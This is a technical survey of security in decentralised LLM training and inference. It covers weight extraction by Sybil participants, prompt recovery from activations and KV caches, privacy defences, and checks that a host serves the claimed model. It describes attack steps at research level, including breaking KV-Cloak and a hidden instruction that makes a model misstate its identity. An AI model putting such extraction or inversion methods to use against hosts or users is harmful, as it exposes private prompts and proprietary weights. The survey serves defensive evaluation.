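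In federated fine-tuning and data-parallel training, participants normally hold the full weights, so the training software cannot stop them from copying the model, though a contract can forbid it. Pipeline parallelism gives each participant only one stage, which protects the model until someone collects the other stages. A newer scheme keeps changing the weights so that stages collected at different times do not work together, but it fails if enough participants collude at once.

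### Collecting the stages one at a time

A participant can leave, rejoin under a new name and receive a different stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2025) calls this a piecewise Sybil attack. Suppose the hospitals' model runs in four stages with ten copies of each, and the organisers fill the 40 places at random from a large pool of machines. An attacker who owns 1% of the pool has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of holding all four stages at once. If the organisers refill the places at random 100 times, the attacker will almost certainly have held each stage at least once.

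Early in training, the weights change so quickly that stages copied weeks apart would work poorly together. A finished model's weights stay the same, so an attacker can take as long as necessary to copy all the stages.

Contributors to Pluralis-8B could have collected only the five middle stages. Pluralis had machines at every stage and saved checkpoints from them. Avraham and colleagues' claim that no single party ever possesses the full weights can therefore be true only of the contributors.

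### Changing the weights without changing the model

Long and colleagues, who work at Pluralis, make copied stages go out of date. Let $V$ be the last weight matrix of one stage and $U$ the first matrix of the next. At regular intervals, the two machines do the following:

1. The first machine generates a random invertible matrix $T$ and its inverse, and sends them to the second.
2. The first machine replaces $V$ with $VT$, and the second replaces $U$ with $T^{-1}U$.
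3. Both delete $T$. Its effect remains in the weights, and the next change adds to it.

The model computes the same function as before because the two matrices cancel:

$$(XVT)(T^{-1}U) = XVU$$

Here is an example with a single input $x = (1, 2)$ and one small matrix in each stage:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first stage sends $xV = (3, 2)$ and the second turns it into $(6, 5)$. The machines then make two changes, using

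$$T_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| | First stage's matrix | Second stage's matrix | Sent between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | (3, 2) | (6, 5) |
| After $T_1$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | (3, 5) | (6, 5) |
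| After $T_2$ | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}$ | (8, 5) | (6, 5) |

An attacker who copied the first stage after $T_1$ and the second after $T_2$ would get $(3, 5)$ from the first and the wrong output, $(-4, 5)$, from the second. The attacker could repair this mismatch, because whoever holds the second stage during the second change receives $T_2$. After a third change, the repair would need $T_2T_3$, but the attacker would know only $T_3$. The protocol therefore makes newcomers wait for two changes before they receive a stage.

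In a transformer such as Llama, each layer also adds its input to its output. The scheme has to put an extra matrix on this path, and that matrix depends on the transformations at both ends of the stage. An attacker therefore needs every stage from within three consecutive changes, not just matching pairs of neighbours.

### How many stages and colluders

If an attacker owns a fraction $p$ of the pool, each of $S$ stages has $R$ copies, and the machines make $N$ changes, Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a complete set that fits together as

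$$1 - \left(1 - \left(1 - (1-p)^{3R}\right)^{S}\right)^{N-2}$$

The table applies this formula to an attacker with 1% of the pool when each stage has ten copies. It covers a million changes, which take about a year at one every 30 seconds.

| Stages | Chance of collecting the model |
|---|---|
| 4 | Nearly 100% |
| 8 | Nearly 100% |
| 16 | 0.04% |
| 32 | Less than one in a trillion |

The real chances should be lower, because the formula assumes that the organisers reassign every place at each change, while the proposed protocol leaves machines at their stages. Even so, the scheme clearly needs many stages, and the hospitals' four would not be enough.

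The formula treats colluders as one attacker with their combined share of the machines. Long and colleagues assume that this share is tiny, from 0.001% to 1%, and acknowledge that security weakens when many participants are dishonest. An honest majority is not enough, because with 16 stages and ten copies of each, a coalition that owns 20% of the pool has about a 16% chance of holding every stage at the same moment. Its copies would fit together immediately because all the transformations cancel.

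### Accuracy and overhead

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them and so keep rounding errors small. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. With 16-bit numbers, errors built up until the models were unusable. Each machine could avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of its weights on disk and applying the changes to that copy.

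For Llama 3.2 1B, a change every 30 seconds made answers about 3% slower, added 0.1% to network traffic and used 10% more graphics memory. The researchers also trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens. The final loss was within 0.01 of the loss from ordinary training, and training took 1.6% longer. All these tests simulated the participants on one machine, so they don't include the delays and failures of a real network.

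The training tests used the Muon optimiser. The published method does not support AdamW, because AdamW keeps running averages of squared gradients. Squaring discards the signs, so a machine cannot convert those averages when the weights change. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, so a similar run would need a different optimiser or a new version of the method.

### Two ways to fit the pieces together

An attacker could try to calculate the missing transformation from activations. If the same text passes through the network twice, the activations at a boundary are $X$ the first time and $X\hat{T}$ the second, where $\hat{T}$ combines all the changes in between. With enough independent rows in $X$, the attacker can solve for $\hat{T}$. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the same text rarely reaches the attacker twice. They expect comparisons with other machines to expose an attacker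 who forces a match by sending false activations.

Repeated text is easier to arrange once the model is open to customers, because an attacker with a customer account could send the same prompts before and after changing stages. For a model with a hidden width of 4,096, prompts totalling 4,096 tokens could in principle be enough, though the attacker would need more if some prompts went to other machines. The paper does not test this attack, so an operator should test it before relying on the scheme to protect a finished model.

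The other approach is to retrain the mismatched pieces until they work together. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, a model that combined layers from different times was no better than one with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 on web text took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach the same level from scratch, and retraining it to 17 took about 80%.

These figures fall short of the goal set in Pluralis' *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, which is for extraction to cost more than training the model. Long and colleagues argue that even 10% of the training cost would be beyond most attackers. Whether it is depends on the size of the model, and training from scratch in this test took only 20 billion tokens.

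The test was also hard for the attacker because every layer was a separate stage and none matched. A model split into four stages would leave only three boundaries to repair. The attacker might also freeze the copied weights and train just one connecting matrix at each boundary. At a width of 4,096, each matrix would have 16.8 million numbers. This could take far less than 60%, but the paper reports no such test.

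### Weights in enclaves and weights in disguise

A secure enclave can hold the weights on a participant's machine without letting the owner read them, as long as the owner cannot carry out the physical attacks described earlier. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that the main drawback is speed, because enclaves on ordinary processors multiply matrices much more slowly than graphics cards do. It also describes a common compromise, in which the enclave does the light operations and an untrusted graphics card does the heavy multiplications using disguised weights.

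Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that seven such disguises use only four kinds of change: shuffling a matrix's columns, rescaling them, altering a few entries, and adding a mask that affects only a few dimensions. None of these changes hides the direction of most columns. The attacker records several disguised versions of the same weights, compares the versions to remove the masks, and matches the columns to those of the public model the owner started from. A little fine-tuning corrects the remaining errors.

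In tests on classification tasks with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the stolen models averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy, depending on the disguise. An attacker with the real weights reached 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same small dataset reached 62.5%. Zhou and colleagues then designed a stronger disguise that mixes columns and rows, which reduced the attacker's accuracy to 62.2%. They tested it only against the original attack and do not claim that it is secure in general.

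*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes another attack, which recovers all the weights, layer by layer, from a system that saves time by reusing a fixed set of noise vectors.

These disguises are weak because the enclave must undo them for every input with little computation. Thoroughly mixing all the columns would take as much work to undo as the multiplication itself. Unextractable Protocol Models can use thorough mixing because it merges the inverse into the next stage's weights only once each time the mixing changes. However, a public starting model would probably help an attacker there too, since they could look for the rotation that best matches the original weights to the disguised ones. The scheme is therefore better suited to models trained from scratch than to fine-tuned public models.

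### Tuning a stand-in for a private model

A company can also keep its model and send the hospitals a weaker substitute. *GradOT* (2025) describes offsite-tuning, in which the company sends a few of the model's real layers and a compressed version of the rest, called an emulator. The hospitals train only the real layers and return them, and the company puts them back into the full model.

*FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that this improved the model very little, and proposed a larger stand-in that clients train as a whole. The owner measures how much each layer changes the activations, removes the layers that change them least, and sends the rest to the clients. After federated training with LoRA, the owner copies the tuned layers back into the original model.

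The table shows average accuracy on eight question-answering and language tasks. The private model was Llama 2 7B, and the stand-in contained half of it.

| Model | Who holds it | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Private model before tuning | Owner | 50.5% |
| Stand-in before tuning | Clients | 37.3% |
| Stand-in after tuning | Clients | 64.3% |
| Private model after federated offsite-tuning | Owner | 53.0% |
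| Private model after FedProxy | Owner | 69.9% |
| Private model tuned on pooled data | Owner | 77.2% |

Fan and colleagues cite the untuned stand-in's low score as evidence of protection. But after training, every client holds a model that beats the original private model on these tasks. The clients also receive about 3.5 billion of the private model's 7 billion weights, because the stand-in consists of its actual layers. The researchers say they mean to reduce exposure of the private model and offer no formal guarantee. A better stand-in helps the owner's model learn more but also exposes more of that model to the clients.

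Offsite-tuning also affects patients' privacy. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the finished model runs on the owner's server, so users have to send their data there. The hospitals' notes would stay on site during training, but doctors would send the company new notes every time they used the model.

### Copying a model through its answers

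All these methods protect a model's weights, but a competitor can copy many of the model's abilities without having the weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many prompts and trains another model on the answers. Distillation is also an ordinary research technique, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests across accounts and platforms, which would make limits on each account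 less effective.

The Chinese embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios argued at the time that distilled models' abilities may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Distillation would be even harder to control in a network of volunteers than it is for a company. The participant that runs the last stage can record the answers to other people's prompts, so it could build a training set without sending any requests of its own.

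## Keeping prompts private on machines run by others

A volunteer who runs one stage of a shared model can usually read the prompts that pass through it, even though they arrive as lists of numbers. If the weights are public, the volunteer can search for the text that produces those numbers, which takes about two minutes for a short prompt. Noise and shuffling have mostly failed to prevent this. Cryptographic methods give much stronger protection, but one of them takes about five minutes to process a 128-token prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model.

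### What each host receives

Suppose a clinic has no graphics card and uses the hospitals' model through four volunteers, each running eight of the model's 32 layers. In a system like Petals, the first volunteer receives the prompt's embeddings and can look them up in the public embedding table to recover the words. The other three receive activations from layers 8, 16 and 24.

*Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a current system that offers models with up to 235 billion parameters. The system can run a request on the user's own machine, send the prompt as text to another machine that holds the whole model, or split the model by layers across several machines. It authenticates and encrypts connections between machines so that outsiders can't read the traffic, but a host has to decrypt the activations to compute on them. A group can limit who sees its prompts by setting up a private mesh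 instead of joining the public one.

### Searching one token at a time

In models like Llama, the activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a host can recover the prompt from left to right. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, each activation vector has two numbers, and the host receives (0.2, 0.9) for the first position. It runs each word through its own copy of the earlier layers. "Fever" gives (0.7, 0.1), "cough" gives (0.2, 0.9) and "rash" gives (0.5, 0.4), so the first word is "cough". To find the second word, the host tries "cough fever", "cough cough" and "cough rash" and compares the results with the second vector.

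With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a prompt of $N$ tokens, this takes at most $V \times N$ attempts instead of $V^N$. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 256-token note would take at most 33 million attempts.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, made the search much faster by first trying tokens that a language model predicted were likely. This took an average of about 100 attempts per position, or 26,000 for the note. Different machines round numbers differently, so the attack accepts a token whose vector is close enough to the observed one.

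They tested 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same architecture as the hospitals' model. They recovered every text exactly from the activations of layers 1, 6, 11 and 16, and 99.7% of texts from layer 26. Smaller tests on texts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, explain why the search rarely finds a wrong match. They proved that, with probability one over the random starting weights, any two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ give different activations at the last position:

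$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The proof treats weights as exact numbers, but computers round them, so the researchers also checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts for matches and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the representations of the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. More layers therefore do not erase the prompt.

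In principle, the last position's vector alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the prompt from that vector to future work. Their algorithm, SipIt, needs the vectors for every position, and hosts in a split model receive all of them.

### Larger models and medical text

Testing many tokens on a very large model takes a lot of computation. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first adjust a set of vectors until the vectors produce activations close to the observed ones. For each position, they then test only the ten tokens nearest to the adjusted vector and ten that a smaller language model predicts.

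On Llama 65B, a host that received activations after 20 layers recovered 92% of the tokens in airline reviews, and a second host, after 60 layers, recovered 88%. The second host recovered 66% of names and other key terms exactly. Accuracy falls with depth because the adjustment becomes harder, even though the activations still identify the prompt.

In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) found that a simpler attack was enough on newer models. The attack adjusts all positions together and picks the nearest token for each. On Qwen3-8B, it recovered 99% of the tokens in online medical consultations, which averaged 112 tokens.

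An attack can recover most tokens and still make an error in most passages. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) recovered 94% of tokens from the middle of GPT-2 but only 14% of 32-token passages without a mistake. Recovery also depends on the type of text. A simpler attack recovered 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia text and 100% in synthetic clinical notes that followed fixed templates. Politis and Pappas caution that this does not measure recovery from real clinical records, but hospitals that use standard forms should test recovery on their own records.

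| Attack | Model | Activations available to the host | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | After layer 1 | 100% of prompts exactly |
| Thomas and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | After layer 26 of 32 | 99.7% of prompts exactly |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, rounded to 4 bits | One layer, 10-token prompts | 100% of tokens |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama 65B | After layer 60 of 80 | 88% of tokens |
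| Fan and Wang | Qwen3-8B | After the user's own layers | 99% of tokens |
| Politis and Pappas | GPT-2 | After layer 6 of 12 | 94% of tokens |

These attacks use the weights of the layers before the host's own. Keeping some of those weights secret helps only a little. When Qu and colleagues hid the LoRA adapters of a fine-tuned 65-billion-parameter model, the attacker estimated the adapters along with the prompt and still recovered 85% of tokens. Attackers can also train a small classifier on activations. According to *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), this works because activations from the same token form distinct clusters.

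### Stored keys and values

Servers cache attention keys and values so that they don't have to reprocess the whole prompt for each new token. For the hospitals' model, the cache for a 256-token note is about 34 MB. Services often move caches to other machines or share them between requests, so people who never handle the activations may be able to read the caches.

The first layer's values are especially easy to decode. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, give the value vector for a token $t$ as

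$$v(t) = W_V\,N(E[t]) + \beta_V$$

where $E[t]$ is the token's embedding, $N$ is the layer's normalisation step, and $W_V$ and $\beta_V$ are weights. All of these are public in an open model, and none depends on the rest of the prompt. An attacker can calculate $v(t)$ for the whole vocabulary once and use it as a dictionary.

Users who share a cache can learn parts of each other's prompts without reading the cache directly. *CachePrune* (2026) describes attacks in which a user sends a guess at part of someone else's prompt. The server answers faster if the cache already has matching entries, so the attacker can keep guessing and reconstruct the prompt piece by piece. The simplest fix is to stop sharing caches between users, which gives up some of the speed gained from caching.

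Ordinary software flaws may also expose prompts. Underhill (2026), at *DEF CON 34*, reports ten vulnerabilities, including critical memory-safety flaws, in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models. Operators whose hosts use it should install the fixes and check whether strangers can reach the affected code over the network.

### Keeping the outer layers with the user

The clinic could run the first few layers on its own computer, which would take a little under half a gigabyte of memory per layer. The first volunteer could then no longer look up the embeddings directly, but it could still search for the prompt by running the same public layers itself. Every attack in the table works on activations that have passed through at least one layer.

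Keeping the last layers on the user's machine hides the model's output probabilities from the hosts. However, the answer's tokens also go back through the chain, so the hosts can search for them in the same way. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) warns that earlier research on split models largely overlooked leaks of the answer. The last layer's activations also reveal the prompt, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recommends treating the activations and the text as equally sensitive.

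### Adding noise

Noise stops SipIt's search only if it makes a wrong token match better than the right one. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still recovers the prompt if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Noise strong enough to prevent recovery may also degrade the model's output.

Thomas and colleagues added noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the embeddings of Gemma 2 2B and measured how it affected the model's performance and the attack's ability to recover prompts. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the model performed as well as before, and the attack still reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect recovery. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the model kept 6% of its benchmark score, but the attack reached 0.91. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits reduced the benchmark score by 8%, and the attack's score fell to 0.88.

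Carefully chosen changes to the activations work better than random noise. Fan and Wang's defence, PriPert, looks for changes that cause large errors in the reconstructed prompt but small ones in the model's output. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, train the model to send activations that carry less information about the prompt, and report that this lowers attack success by up to 35% compared with existing defences.

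Mixing in other text has similar limits. Politis and Pappas tested a defence that blends each activation with a private decoy from an earlier batch. The attacker reconstructed at most 1.5% of passages exactly, but still recovered at least 83% of tokens and about half to two-thirds of names. The defence also raised the model's perplexity by 27% to 32%.

### Shuffling and rotating activations

Three private-inference schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, let a server see activations in shuffled order. *CENTAUR* (2024) argues that the shuffling is hard to undo because even 768 numbers have 768! possible orders.

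Shuffling a vector's entries doesn't stop an attacker from identifying it, because the attacker can sort the entries and compare them with each candidate vector, also sorted. For example, (0.4, −0.2, 0.9) and its shuffled version (0.9, 0.4, −0.2) both sort to (−0.2, 0.4, 0.9). Shuffling the tokens' positions doesn't help much either. Only one vector depends on a single token, so the attacker finds that one first, then the one that depends on two tokens, and so on. With both kinds of shuffling applied at once, Thomas and colleagues recovered 97.6% to 98.9% of prompts exactly on Llama 3.1 8B.

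Shuffling worked much better when combined with a little noise. On Gemma 2 2B, noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ reduced the attack's ROUGE-L score to 0.07 with no measurable loss of performance. Thomas and colleagues call this a potential solution but warn that an improved attack might succeed.

Their caution seems justified after Yi and colleagues broke KV-Cloak, a more elaborate scheme for protecting caches. KV-Cloak rotates the vectors in a block of the cache, adds a marker to one of them, shuffles their order and mixes them with a secret matrix. It chooses a new order for each block but reuses the other secrets. The attack has four steps:

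1. The attacker sends a prompt that repeats one token. All the first-layer value vectors in a block are then the same, so shuffling changes only the marker's position. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible orders but only 16 distinguishable results.
2. The attacker collects all 16 results and subtracts them from each other. The repeated text cancels out, which reveals the marker and the mixing matrix.
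3. The attacker knows the original vector of the repeated token, and uses it to work out the rotation.
4. The attacker removes the disguise from another user's cache and looks up each vector in the dictionary.

In tests on 3,000 real prompts with models of up to 32 billion parameters, Yi and colleagues recovered all the tokens but not their order. A language model then arranged the tokens into text close in meaning to the original. The attack works only if KV-Cloak uses the same secrets for the attacker's prompt and the victim's. Changing the secrets more often prevents the attacker from reusing them, but Yi and colleagues instead recommend ordinary authenticated encryption for stored caches. This protects a cache from whoever stores it, but not from a volunteer who computes with it, because the volunteer needs it unencrypted.

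### Giving each server some of the tokens

The token search needs an unbroken sequence of activations, so *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) gives each server only some of the tokens. Most of a layer's operations handle each token separately, so each server can do these alone. Other servers calculate attention between pairs of groups of tokens and return partial results, which the first servers combine.

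With eight main servers and groups of eight tokens, each server would see 32 tokens of a 256-token note, in four separate pieces. To continue its search from one piece to the next, it would have to guess the 56 missing tokens between them at once, which is impossible in practice. Attacks that train a model to fill the gaps also did poorly, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.22.

Cascade is fairly fast. On BERT-Large, a small model from 2018, a 128-token prompt took 1.58 seconds across 18 machines, compared with 0.27 seconds without protection. But Thomas and colleagues say that it has no provable security. A leak can also be serious even when the average score is low, because one server sees eight tokens, which is enough to contain a patient's full name. Servers that collude can also combine their pieces to fill the gaps.

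### Computing on secret shares

Multi-party computation can hide every token from every server. The user splits each number that represents the prompt into random shares and sends one to each server. For example, if the arithmetic wraps around at 100, 7 can become 52 and 55, and neither share alone reveals the 7. To multiply it by a weight of 3, one server calculates 3 × 52 = 156, which wraps to 56, and the other calculates 3 × 55 = 165, which wraps to 65. The user adds 56 and 65 to get 121, which wraps to 21, the correct answer.

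The servers can add values and multiply them by public weights without communicating. Other operations, such as those in attention, require them to exchange many messages. On BERT-Large, Thomas and colleagues measured 74 seconds for the Puma scheme and 141 seconds for MPCFormer. Puma sent 27 GB of data for one 128-token prompt, while Cascade with eight main servers sent 0.2 GB.

They also report that Puma takes about five minutes to process 128 tokens on Llama 2 7B and produce just the first token of the answer. Puma assumes that the servers follow the protocol and do not pool their shares.

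### Homomorphic encryption and enclaves

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a single server both add and multiply encrypted numbers, so it can run a model on a prompt it cannot read. Qu and colleagues think this takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. Hybrid schemes reduce the computation by having the server do only the matrix multiplications on encrypted data. The user's computer decrypts each result, does the remaining operations and encrypts it again.

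Hybrid schemes can expose a private model to its users. Some schemes try to prevent this by adding noise to the server's results and shuffling them. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) showed that for a layer with $d$ inputs, $d+1$ queries are enough to recover an exact summary of the layer that does not depend on the order of the shuffled results. A layer with 4,096 inputs would take 4,097 queries. Exposing the model does not matter when it is already public, as the hospitals' model is.

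A secure enclave can process the prompt without showing it to the machine's owner, but a volunteer with physical access could break the protection. *SpliTEE* (2026) speeds up the enclave's work by sending some of the multiplications to an ordinary graphics card, with noise added to hide the inputs. It chooses the amount of noise by training a model to reconstruct prompts from what the card receives.

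### Choosing a protection

The timings in the table are for one pass over 128 tokens and come from Thomas and colleagues' 2025 comparison.

| Protection | Measured cost | What a curious host can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| First layers stay with the user | Memory and computation for those layers | Nearly the whole prompt |
| Noise ($\sigma = 0.01$) | No measurable loss of quality on Gemma 2 2B | Most of the prompt |
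| Shuffling | Little for the shuffling itself | Nearly the whole prompt |
| Shuffling with noise ($\sigma = 0.01$) | No measurable loss of quality on Gemma 2 2B | Very little with the one attack tested |
| Cascade | 1.58 seconds instead of 0.27 on BERT-Large | Short pieces of text, or everything if the servers collude |
| Secret shares (Puma) | 74 seconds on BERT-Large, about five minutes on Llama 2 7B | None of the text, unless the servers collude |
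| Homomorphic encryption | Prohibitive for large models, according to Qu and colleagues | None of the text, if the encryption holds |
| Enclave | Slow on ordinary processors | None of the text, unless the owner breaks the hardware |

The hospitals can avoid the problem because their 16 GB model fits on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Each hospital can run its own copy, and the clinic could use a hospital's copy under a contract that allows the hospital to see the clinic's notes. If they later want a model too large for any one hospital, they could split it among themselves on a private network. Every hospital in the chain would then need permission to read the others' prompts, since encrypted connections do not hide prompts from the hospitals that process them.

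## Verifying which model produced an answer

A host that keeps prompts private can still run the wrong model. Suppose a clinic pays a host for answers from the hospitals' 8-billion-parameter model. The host could store the weights at 4 bits per number instead of 16, which shrinks them from 16 GB to about 4 GB and lets it use cheaper graphics cards. It could also run a smaller model, add hidden instructions to the prompt or edit the answer. The clinic sees only text, and a weaker model's discharge summary may be just as fluent.

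Anyone who holds the weights can catch most of these cheats by running the model once over a sample of finished answers. A user without the weights can use statistical tests on the text, which often miss mild compression, or a cryptographic proof, which takes at least 40 times as long as the computation it checks.

### Substitution in practice

Gao and colleagues audited nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in 2024. Zhou and colleagues report that 11 of the 31 services tested gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Resellers add further uncertainty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one, run by an individual, that draws on more than 54 upstream providers and labels some of its offerings as distilled or degraded.

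A difference between an answer and what the claimed model should produce does not prove fraud, because a bug can also cause one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Users need to detect both fraud and bugs.

Asking a model for its name helps very little. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the answer doesn't show whether the provider has compressed the model or swapped it for a smaller one from the same family, and a hidden instruction can usually make a model give a false name.

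### Why honest machines disagree

Running the same prompt on a trusted machine and comparing the answers fails to verify the model, because machines running the same model round differently, as they do in training. The rounding also changes with the number of other requests the host is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token.

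A practical check therefore has to accept small differences, which lets a host save money by skipping computation that barely affects the output. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) measured how much computation could be saved on Qwen3-4B by skipping the earlier tokens that receive the least attention. On texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, this could save 34% to 55% of the computation while changing each attention output by no more than ordinary rounding does. The user loses little in this case, but pays for computation the host skipped.

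### Fingerprints of activations

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the host keep a small record of the model's activations. Large activations survive rounding better than small ones, so the record covers only those:

1. After every 32 new tokens, the host takes the last layer's activation vector and finds its 128 largest entries.
2. It stores their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial. Two points, such as (1, 3) and (2, 5), determine the line $y = 2x + 1$, so the numbers 2 and 1 are enough to recover both values. In the same way, 128 points need 128 coefficients of two bytes each. With two more bytes for the modulus used in the arithmetic, the record takes 258 bytes.
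3. A checker with the same weights runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass. This is faster than generating the answer one token at a time.
4. The checker compares its values with the recorded ones. Computers store a number as a power of two, given by its exponent, times a fraction called the mantissa. The checker rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects it if the mantissas of the remaining values differ by more than 10 units on average, or by a median of more than 8.

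A 256-token answer from the hospitals' model would need eight records, or about 2 KB, whereas its full last-layer activations would take 2 MB.

Ong and colleagues found at most 28 exponent mismatches in honest runs across different GPUs and attention implementations. They found at least 67 when they added hidden instructions, some only four tokens long, and at least 125 when the host ran a different model. All their tests gave the correct result, but 8-bit inference came close to the honest range, and the researchers expected slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

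Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, because it uses a single threshold for all models. With a classifier calibrated for each model, they detected 4-bit weights from the same TOPLOC records after a few tokens. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, compresses each activation vector by multiplying it by a random matrix. It matched or beat TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data.

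Neither fingerprint shows that the model wrote the text. A host can generate an answer with a small model, then run the large model over it once and record genuine activations. The large model processes existing tokens three to five times as fast as it generates new ones, so the host avoids most of the cost of generating the answer with it.

Verifying which model produced an answer also matters in reinforcement learning. In 2025, Prime Intellect, which developed TOPLOC, used it to check the answers that outside machines submitted for training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. A contributor to such a run could take the same shortcut, so the organisers also need to check how each token was chosen.

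### Repeating the random choices

Token-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, makes that check possible. Most serving software picks a token by adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total. If the host and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token.

Suppose the model gives "fever" a score of 5.0 and "cough" 4.8, and the seed adds 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.7, so the right choice is "cough". If the host returned "fever", the checker records the gap of 0.4. In general, for the token $t^*$ that the host returned and the token $\hat t$ that the checker would have picked, the gap is

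$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score, $g$ is the random number and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how much randomness counts. Rounding changes the choice only when two totals are almost tied, so honest gaps are rare and small. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models with a false alarm rate of 1%. They detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the stored attention keys and values took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, or 4 to 20 answers of 256 tokens. On a Qwen model with many specialised parts, differences between honest providers' graphics cards hid the smallest change, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

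The host must not choose the seed, or it could try many seeds until one gave the answer it wanted. Users can avoid the need for a seed by asking for the most likely token every time. However, a dishonest host could recognise such requests and run the real model only for those.

### Choosing a threshold and counting the errors

In TOPLOC's tests, an honest host produced at most 28 mismatches, and the mildest cheat, a hidden instruction, produced 67. Any threshold between those figures would have separated the honest hosts from the cheats. Ong and colleagues chose 38, which is closer to the honest result and so more likely than a higher threshold to catch cheats milder than the ones they tried.

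The main hardware test produced no false alarms on 400 prompts, but the actual false alarm rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.75%, a test of that size would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. At that rate, an honest host would face 750 false alarms per 100,000 requests.

SVIP, an earlier fingerprint that uses a small trained model to check activations, has published error rates above zero. Ong and colleagues list them as 3% false alarms and 4.41% missed cheats. If a checker tested 100,000 requests, the expected results would be:

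| Share of requests with a cheat | False alarms | Missed cheats | Cheats caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 2,970 | 44 | 956 | 24% |
| 10% | 2,700 | 441 | 9,559 | 78% |
| All | 0 | 4,410 | 95,590 | 100% |

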